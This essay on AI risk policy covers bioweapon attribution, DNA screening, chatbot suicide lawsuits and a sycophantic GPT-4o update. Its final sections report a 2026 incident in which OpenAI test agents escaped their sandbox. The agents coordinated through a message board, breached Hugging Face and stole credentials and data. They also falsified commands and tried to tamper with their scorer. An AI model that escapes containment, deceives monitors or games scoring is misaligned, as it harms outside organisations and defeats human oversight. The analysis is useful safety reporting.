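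A deliberately engineered virus might be easier to recognise. The startup Radical Numerics says its model can tell AI-engineered pathogens from natural ones. But the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense thinks the United States is still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for a biological attack, and that AI could design biological agents that evade existing attribution methods.

If investigators established that the pandemic was an attack, they would still have to determine what part the AI played. An AI system that designed part of the virus might leave a trace in the genetic sequence, but one that only explained methods and corrected mistakes would not, because the virus would be no different from one made by a person who had learned the same things from a supervisor. The trials above mostly concern the second kind of help.

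The remaining evidence would be in records. A company that ran the model on its own computers might still have the conversation. But if it keeps conversations longer only when a safety system flags them, those that got past the safety system are the most likely to be gone. The company would also have to search for evidence against itself. If the attacker ran an open-weight model at home, the only copy of the conversation might be on his computer. A supplier's records could lead the police to someone who had bought synthetic DNA, but they wouldn't show where the buyer got his advice. Arresting the attacker and seizing his laptop would probably do more to establish the AI's role than studying the virus would.

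A finding that a person used an AI system to commit mass murder would count against making models more capable only if it also showed that a weaker model would not have been enough. Investigators could partly test this by asking older models the attacker's questions. If a two-year-old open-weight model gave equally useful answers, stopping the next training run would not have prevented the attack, though it might prevent a worse one.

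A government could blame AI for a pandemic on incomplete evidence, or just as easily blame a foreign laboratory. The White House, for example, has settled on a cause for COVID-19 that the WHO's advisers consider unproven.

### Why a disaster could increase demand for AI

Even if everyone agreed that an AI system had helped to cause the pandemic, people might still want more AI. They would be desperate for vaccines and treatments, and AI companies would be offering to speed up both.

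This demand already exists. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in November 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to use AI to find new medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Both purposes need capable models, and an actual attack would make both look more urgent.

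The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* imagines developers responding to an AI-made bioweapon by calling for better defences. It also gives them a second excuse. If the attacker had tricked the model into helping, they could say that the trick worked only because the model was too dumb to notice, so the solution is a more intelligent one. A more capable model may well be better at recognising what a user is up to, but that wouldn't stop someone who has removed the safeguards from an open-weight model. The excuse also depends on developers being able to make a model inclined to refuse as reliably as they can make it clever.

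The supplement also uses COVID-19 as an example of a wasted warning. It argues that even a small chance that risky virus research had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest work, yet in August 2025 such research was continuing with few restrictions. That example became weaker in July 2026, when, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the US government stopped federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Governments can therefore act against a suspected cause without proof, but this action took more than six years and covers one country's public money. The policy also does not restrict purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. For AI, the government promised a group to monitor developments.

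Demand for defence need not extend to frontier models, because much of the useful work in biology uses specialised models that are comparatively small. A halt could stop the largest general-purpose systems and leave these smaller models alone, which would weaken the companies' argument considerably. But some small biological models could be dangerous too, and a limit on the scale of training would miss them.

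### Filters, DNA orders and open weights

Several narrow fixes could make such an attack less likely. The most obvious is to filter biological questions, but filters have been unreliable. In the study of computer-based tasks, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, though those were mostly 2025 models. Filters can also annoy legitimate biologists.

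Screening of DNA orders comes later in the process. A supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order contains a sequence linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Unlike a filter, screening also works against users of open-weight models, because it doesn't depend on where the customer got his knowledge. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 asking for a legal requirement to screen. The letter warned that AI may erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. The four executives, whose companies build the technology the letter warned about, were asking Congress to regulate a different industry, although leaders of that industry signed too.

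The White House introduced a partial DNA screening requirement on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, but two bills in Congress could close that gap.

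Biosecurity specialists gave the US screening rules qualified praise. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarised their reactions from a report in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only in the US, and that ordering DNA isn't the only route to a dangerous pathogen. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about the rules' effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt them.

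More capable models could also weaken screening. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on a set of tasks that included evading screening. NTI therefore wants the government to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

That leaves limits on publishing open weights. These limits matter more here than for cyberattacks. When a cyber capability reaches criminals six months after the frontier, defenders have had six months to repair their software. But six months is very little time to develop a vaccine, test it and give it to most of the world, even if somebody foresaw the pathogen.

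People who favour a halt argue that each of these measures will sometimes fail, that a single failure could kill millions, and that every new model raises the number of people who might exploit one. If no combination of measures can work, they conclude, the only reliable remedy is not to create the capability. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that no combination can work. An attacker has to get past every barrier, including the physical difficulty of the work, so measures that are each imperfect can still be strong together. Developers could also leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. Someone could later train an open-weight model on what was left out, but they would need the knowledge to do so.

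The most useful evidence for settling the "if" would be a large laboratory trial with current models. Suppose it found that AI gave novices or trained biologists a big advantage, at a time when open-weight models were only months behind and most of the world's DNA suppliers still didn't screen orders. That would be a serious reason to stop making general models better at biology, and no one would have had to die to provide it. The trial would also be better evidence than a pandemic because it would compare people who have AI with people who don't.

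### Carrying out a halt during a pandemic

If the pandemic came before any halt to AI development, a government would still be in some ways unusually well placed to impose one. Governments closed whole industries within weeks in 2020, and ordering their own companies to stop a training run would be simpler than a lockdown. Only a few companies train frontier models, and their data centres are hard to hide.

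A halt that binds every leading developer would be harder to arrange. Governments would have to negotiate it and send inspectors while their best officials were working on hospitals and vaccines and their borders might be closed. They would also have to trust each other, and the last pandemic damaged what trust they had. China withheld records from the WHO, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026. An agreement on AI would require the two countries to share information at least as sensitive as what they refused to share about a virus. AI development could continue in the meantime, because the data centres would keep running and much of an AI company's staff can work from home.

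A severe pandemic is more likely to create demand for drastic action, but it also leaves governments less able to take it. They could wait until the emergency had passed, as the United States did with risky virus research. On that timetable, a halt to frontier development would come more than six years after the first cases, when several more generations of models would already exist. A government would have a much better chance of stopping development in time if it had drafted the order and agreed on inspections with its rivals before anyone fell ill.

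## Harm to chatbot users, and the turn to liability

Investigators of an AI-assisted pandemic might never find the conversation in which the AI helped. When a chatbot user dies, though, the family can often read the conversations on the user's phone or computer. Such conversations are now important evidence in dozens of lawsuits, where the parties dispute what they prove.

### Garcia and the chatbot as a product

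Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with bots on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that it had no proper safeguards against such a relationship, that it drew her son away from his family, and that the app did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them.

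Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, which requires a plaintiff to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A chatbot produces words, which courts don't usually treat as products, but in May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) explains that she treated the mass-marketed app as a product and allowed claims against the supplier of the underlying technology. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the bots' output was protected speech. A judge ruling this early assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether the law would then give her a remedy, so the ruling did not decide why Sewell died.

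No jury decided it either, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that the settlement was "in principle", had undisclosed terms and still needed a court's approval. Wilkins, in *Google Settles With Families Who Say It Killed Their Teen Children*, suspects that the companies feared a trial would expose their internal communications. Settling may well have been best for the families, but it left the public with no findings about the app or the death.

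### Raine and the question of design

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from letting his family see what he was planning, and offered to draft a note. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations.

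The complaint makes seven claims, including strict liability, negligence and wrongful death. Under California law, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweighed its benefits. The Raines claim both. They say OpenAI deliberately designed GPT-4o to remember personal details, show human-like warmth and flatter users so that people would keep using it. They also say a safer design was available, because ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted text and OpenAI could have made it end conversations about suicide in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because cutting off a suicidal teenager might do harm, unlike refusing to reproduce a song lyric. OpenAI would find it harder to answer the Raines' other criticism, that it never directed Adam firmly to human help.

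OpenAI denies responsibility. In a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it said that if Adam's death could be attributed to any cause, it was his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with eleven other California lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By December there were 33 cases, now before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). They still turn largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, to which strict liability wouldn't apply. The litigation could last years, as Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps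 path forward*, reported in July. (The European Union has largely settled this question. Under a directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product.)

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, two weeks after Adam's death, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model absurdly flattering. Users posted examples of it praising silly business ideas and applauding people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the episode in two posts within the week.

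In reinforcement learning, a developer usually combines several reward signals, each scoring a different quality of an answer. OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so training had made the model more agreeable.

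The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. On OpenAI's account, then, the flattery was visible misalignment that came from training.

OpenAI could easily withdraw the update because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the previous version. The company also promised to test for flattery and to let such problems block a release. These promises go beyond fixing one update because they affect how OpenAI trains later models.

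The episode gives the Raines limited help. *Raine v. OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but that admission concerned the April update, which Adam never used. The episode doesn't clear OpenAI either, because the rollback returned everyone to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and Adam had been using an earlier version. If his parents are right, the version OpenAI restored was dangerous.

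According to the complaint, OpenAI's own tests gave GPT-4o a perfect score on self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but a score of 73.5 per cent in longer exchanges. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safety training can become less effective as a conversation goes on.

GPT-4o nevertheless stayed available for a long time, partly because many people liked it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

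### Age checks, crisis responses and new laws

CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide* reports that Character.AI added safety features for teenagers in December 2024, after two lawsuits. In autumn 2025 the company said it would end open-ended chats for anyone under 18. Wilkins reports that, to enforce this, it developed a tool that identifies minors from their conversations and hired another company to check users' identity documents.

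OpenAI focused first on crisis responses. On the day the Raines sued, it published plans to improve how ChatGPT blocks harmful content and to make emergency services easier to reach, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It introduced parental controls a month later.

Age checks do not protect adults. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, was 31 when she died in February 2026. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan no doctor had approved for coming off her medication and urged her not to tell her doctors, IBTimes UK reports. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

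Companion-chatbot laws address some of the same issues. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies that offer AI companions to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service, and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar crisis rules. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. Injured users can sue under the California law for at least $1,000 per violation.

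Legislators have gone furthest in restricting sexual images. From 2 December 2026, EU law prohibits AI systems and practices that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. A company that runs an image generator can comply by filtering requests and results. Someone with an open-weight image model can still make the images at home, though a criminal law at least gives the police grounds to investigate.

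All these measures are narrow fixes. A developer can obey every one of them and train a much more capable model next month.

### What liability can do

Successful lawsuits compensate people, which filters and age checks don't. Making developers pay for foreseeable harm also has an advantage over detailed regulation, because nobody in government has to predict the specific fault. Legislators in 2024, for example, were unlikely to have written a rule about thumbs-up buttons.

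The legal threat to developers is growing. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and that the states cite the models' flattery as evidence that it manipulated users to keep them engaged. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, which comes closer to frontier development itself than the families' suits do. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) notes that in March 2026 courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against prominent social media companies for harm to minors, which suggests that such cases can succeed.

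### Where liability fails

Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is looking for a buyer, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Anyone seeking damages from a bankrupt company has to compete with its other creditors for what is left, so it matters a lot whether courts will also let families sue a richer company further up the supply chain.

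A catastrophe would bankrupt the richer company too. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a million deaths would cost about $13 trillion, far more than any AI developer could pay. Liability stops deterring long before that point, because a company that one disaster would ruin loses nothing more if the disaster is a hundred times worse. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a developer causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, to reflect the larger risk. This might work well for near misses if a jury could sensibly estimate the damage from a disaster that didn't happen. Prison sentences don't depend on whether a company can pay, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would introduce criminal penalties.

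It is difficult to prove that a chatbot caused harm, even when the harm is small. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would have died whatever the chatbot wrote, and the chatbot may have helped others stay alive. Nobody can tell from a transcript what a person would have done without the chatbot's answer, even if the answer was terrible.

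The causal chain is longer still when a user hurts somebody else. Authorities say an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. OpenAI had closed her account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged it for gun violence, but she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that 37 lawsuits now accuse the company of failing to warn the police. The latest thirty allege that its public-relations side overruled the safety team. OpenAI says this is false. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in three suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information.

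Finally, liability depends on working courts. If an AI system escaped human control and did irreversible damage to society, there might be no judge to hear the case and no one to enforce the judgment. A developer that expected this outcome would have no reason to fear being sued over it.

### Why a training fault led to narrow fixes

The flattering update is about as clear an example of a fault caused by training as anyone is likely to get, because OpenAI itself traced the behaviour to the reward. Yet the company and almost everyone else treated it as a defect in one product.

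One reason is that the most serious alleged harms came to individuals, at different times and in different places, so the public never had one sudden event to react to. Even a single event can lead to lawsuits in separate courts. After Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025, one lawsuit over her death went to a state court and another over his went to a federal court, where a judge refused to halt it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI could also withdraw the update within days, so nobody had to ask what to do about a fault that a company couldn't withdraw.

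The Raines also had a company to sue and existing law to sue under. Design-defect law tends to favour narrow fixes, because a plaintiff does best by describing a safer version of the same product. The Raines ask for damages and better safeguards, and their case is strongest if OpenAI knew how to build those safeguards and chose not to. Someone arguing for a halt needs nearly the opposite claim, that developers can't reliably control what training produces. OpenAI's account of the flattering update supports that claim better than the Raines' complaint does, because it describes sensible changes that combined to produce something nobody intended.

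Harm to chatbot users still doesn't very strongly support the case against frontier development itself. OpenAI found the cause of the problem and could correct it, and the danger doesn't clearly grow with capability. The bots that Sewell Setzer talked to in 2024 were far weaker than today's models. A more capable model's flattery might be more persuasive, but the model might also be better at detecting that a user is in trouble.

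Recurrence would be more worrying. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from its app. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with him and didn't end them when he asked whether he should kill himself. If a court found this to be true, it would suggest that the problem had continued despite a year of attempts to fix it, and even after the model widely blamed for it was gone.

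OpenAI's failure to foresee the April update's behaviour also matters beyond chatbots. The company learned how bad the problem was only after releasing the update to the public, and flattery is unusually easy for the public to notice. Reward hacking by an agent may be much harder to notice. An agent can also act on other people's computers, and restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't undo what the agent did there.

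## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Until then, reward hacking had mostly been a nuisance inside AI companies, but this time it harmed an outside organisation. People still disagree about whether the main fault lay in OpenAI's security or in its training.

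Most of the evidence comes from two reports that appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and how they reasoned. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Both sides also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on that question comes only from OpenAI.

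### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent was given a program with a known flaw and had to use it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, which would prove that it had broken in. Under the instructions, an agent that got in any other way would fail. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, a closed environment with no access to the internet or to the other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to know the most its models could do.

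From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. About 95 per cent of those that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents.

Many of the tasks, 30 to 40 per cent according to ExploitGym's creators, were impossible because the flaw the agent was supposed to use didn't lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents later discussed with each other, so the trouble came overwhelmingly from agents that were stuck.

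### Two months of warnings

The behaviour began well before the test. On 12 May an agent in an unrelated training run needed a protein data file that it couldn't reach. It left a note requesting the file on a server that OpenAI used to supply agents with software packages. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had used the server to get onto the internet, and around the same time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and going online without permission.

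On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the people on call said there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the server, and OpenAI then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the server on 6 July, closed the security holes it had found and resumed testing the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time.

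Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a series of signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

### The attack

Agents got out again by exploiting flaws in the rebuilt server that its maker did not know about. They had reached the internet by the early hours of 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild.

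That evening an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, which had concluded that its task was impossible, posted a request for help on the server. More than 50 agents were using the new board within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it.

According to a short summary that Greenblatt (2026) published under the same title as the full report, the agents solved their original problem within four hours. They worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the research paper that describes the test, and inferred from it that the scoring software would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat it.

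Wijk and colleagues describe three main lines of work. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to hack with easier ones, some tried to falsify the record of their own actions, and some tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could tamper with it. When PHASEONE10841 was running low on budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and far more budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. The project could therefore outlast any one agent, so limiting how long each agent could run might not have stopped it.

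The agents' search for information about the scorer led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find records of earlier ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Early the next morning the same agent made the company's servers disclose internal files, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. By that afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure, and copied private data and four private code repositories.

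Very few agents refused or held back. Wijk and colleagues cite only one that stayed out entirely, after it had judged another agent's uploads to be malicious. Another noticed that a stolen key would let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either, though it kept using the company's stolen credentials. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had found on a hacked machine. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked complied. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it.

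Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion from start to finish. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data.

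By then agents were also attacking OpenAI. On 19 July they took over machines in its research network, which set off another alarm, and staff stopped the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them in response to its own break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. OpenAI therefore identified its agents as the attackers with Hugging Face's help, a week after the attack had ended.

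OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July. By then it had blocked ExploitGym, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, cut most of the research environment's network access and begun rebuilding the compromised systems. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, and wider pauses in training followed.

### The case for a security failure

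On the simplest account, OpenAI told AI agents that were skilled at hacking to hack in a poorly contained environment. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a server that could reach the internet, and staff kept the tests going after an alarm. OpenAI had also removed most of the protections it uses on its commercial products.

OpenAI has some evidence that those protections matter. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model breaks into off-limits infrastructure during ExploitGym. Running the model with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A second AI model that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the cases OpenAI tried. The company has also expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning (chain of thought). It says its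 current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI made these estimates itself, when it already knew what to look for, and some are preliminary. Still, they make it hard to argue that the breach was unavoidable. Running the test on machines not connected to any network would also have prevented it.

The hundredfold reduction is less reassuring at OpenAI's scale. As a rough illustration, 1 per cent of the 1,200 agents that used the message board is 12, and a single agent's request for help was enough to start the board. One agent found both the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers. Once such a discovery was on the board, other agents could copy it. A safeguard that stops 99 agents in 100 may therefore fail against a group unless it also stops the agents from communicating.

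### The case for a training failure

Security can explain only why the agents were able to get out. To find out why they tried, OpenAI went back through the training of the models involved and searched for similar behaviour.

It found many examples. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by sending it inputs and observing the outputs, without seeing the program itself. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, got hold of the hidden program, copied it into its answer and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more power over the machine than intended, used it to take control of the system, and changed the time. OpenAI says that models were also rewarded in cases like these. Each reward taught the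 model to look for a way around the limits whenever the intended route was blocked.

During at least one of the training runs that produced the research model, it began to probe infrastructure outside its task more often. Cheating also rose over the training runs OpenAI examined. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing each other data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this habit began with legitimate teamwork training, which rewarded agents for collaborating through an official tool, and that the agents carried it over to situations where they didn't have the tool. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board was open.

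A rising rate does not conclusively prove that the rewards were the cause. Models become more skilful during training, and a more skilful model could probe more often just because it notices more openings. The best test would be to retrain the model without the faulty rewards and see whether it still behaves this way. OpenAI reports no such experiment. According to The Decoder, METR had called for this kind of inquiry after serious incidents, including into whether the developer's planned remedies would address the root cause.

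But OpenAI has little to gain from blaming its own training, so its admission is more believable. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company sees the breach as a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI is more defensive in places in the technical report, where it calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This is hard to accept, because impossible tasks were common in ExploitGym and also turned up in ordinary training, OpenAI had deliberately trained for persistence, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

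More than one model behaved this way. Wijk and colleagues' transcripts include 122 from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used them to regain administrator control. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but its final training was different. But all of these models came from one company and may share the same fault.

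### What the agents were after

OpenAI says that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues put more emphasis on the agents' interest in the scorer. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI system did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it closely, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the agents already had a way to produce every flag, so finding answers is unlikely to have been their main motive.

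Stealing an answer leaves the scorer intact, but an agent that learns to control the scorer can get high marks for anything. Scores are also used in training, so if agents had tampered with a scorer during a training run rather than a test, OpenAI could have unknowingly rewarded the tampering.

On either account, the agents were pursuing a high score. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, similarly said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously as it mapped out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). An intruder that doesn't want to do damage can still take over a company's servers if it expects to find something useful there.

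Wijk and colleagues found some evidence for a more alarming interpretation, that the agents were resisting human control. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another or showing a false result. Agents often looked for ways around automated security checks at both companies, and one gave a malicious code change a harmless-looking description. The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway.

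The agents aimed most of their deception at the scorer, though. The falsified commands were small, obvious trials, and the agents very rarely discussed hiding anything from people. Many also took part in experiments likely to crash their own run, because the results would help the group. Other agents sometimes pressed them to do it, and one agent with a large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after others on the board urged it to. Agents that were each trying to keep themselves running wouldn't act this way. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to come back.

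The transcripts don't completely rule out a worse motive. The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Its summary of the disguised code change, for instance, didn't make clear that the change was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed.

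The pursuit of a score explains the evidence better than resistance to control does. That explanation is only partly reassuring, because a scorer is a form of oversight and the agents put enormous effort into defeating it. Nobody knows what they would have done if they had believed a human would grade them. Their techniques for falsifying commands would have worked on a human reader too, and those techniques altered the transcripts the investigators used.

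### "Loss of control" and "rogue"

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has described the breach as a loss of control. It plainly was one in the sense that, for more than a week, OpenAI neither directed its agents nor knew what they were doing, and the attack on Hugging Face ended without OpenAI deciding to end it. It probably wasn't one under the Institute for Security and Technology's stricter definition, which requires that the operator be unable to prevent or constrain the outcome. OpenAI could have shut the agents down in June if it had understood the alarm, and it stopped them within hours of the July alarm.

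Techdirt, a technology news site, has objected to the word "rogue", which much of the press used. The word is worth avoiding because it suggests a machine that has turned against its maker, whereas these agents did more or less what their training had rewarded. It also draws attention away from the people who built the sandbox, set the rewards and let the tests continue. But the agents weren't obeying orders either, since their instructions ruled out what they did. The US agencies' later term, "control incident", fits the breach well, because no operator or attacker had asked for what the agents did.

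### Would better isolation be enough?

On the first of the three questions, no person directed the attack, so the causes were the set-up and the behavior that training produced. Both were necessary for the breach. Good isolation would have kept the agents from getting out, though they would still have looked for a way. If they had been trained differently, most of them would probably have given up on the impossible tasks or honestly reported that they had failed.

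Better isolation would have prevented the incident without any change to the next training run, but it wouldn't have removed the disposition that made isolation necessary. On 6 July OpenAI fixed the security flaws it knew about and left the models as they were. In less than two days the agents were back on the internet through different flaws, and they rebuilt their message board by a different method. A more thorough repair might have held for longer, but the same models would have kept testing it.

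Besides stricter isolation and monitoring, OpenAI intends to penalise such behaviour during training, test models that it never releases, and set thresholds at which it will interrupt a training run. If these changes work, they would remove the disposition itself, and this incident would lend much less support to the case for a halt. But they might only teach models to avoid the monitors, and that failure would be hard to detect.

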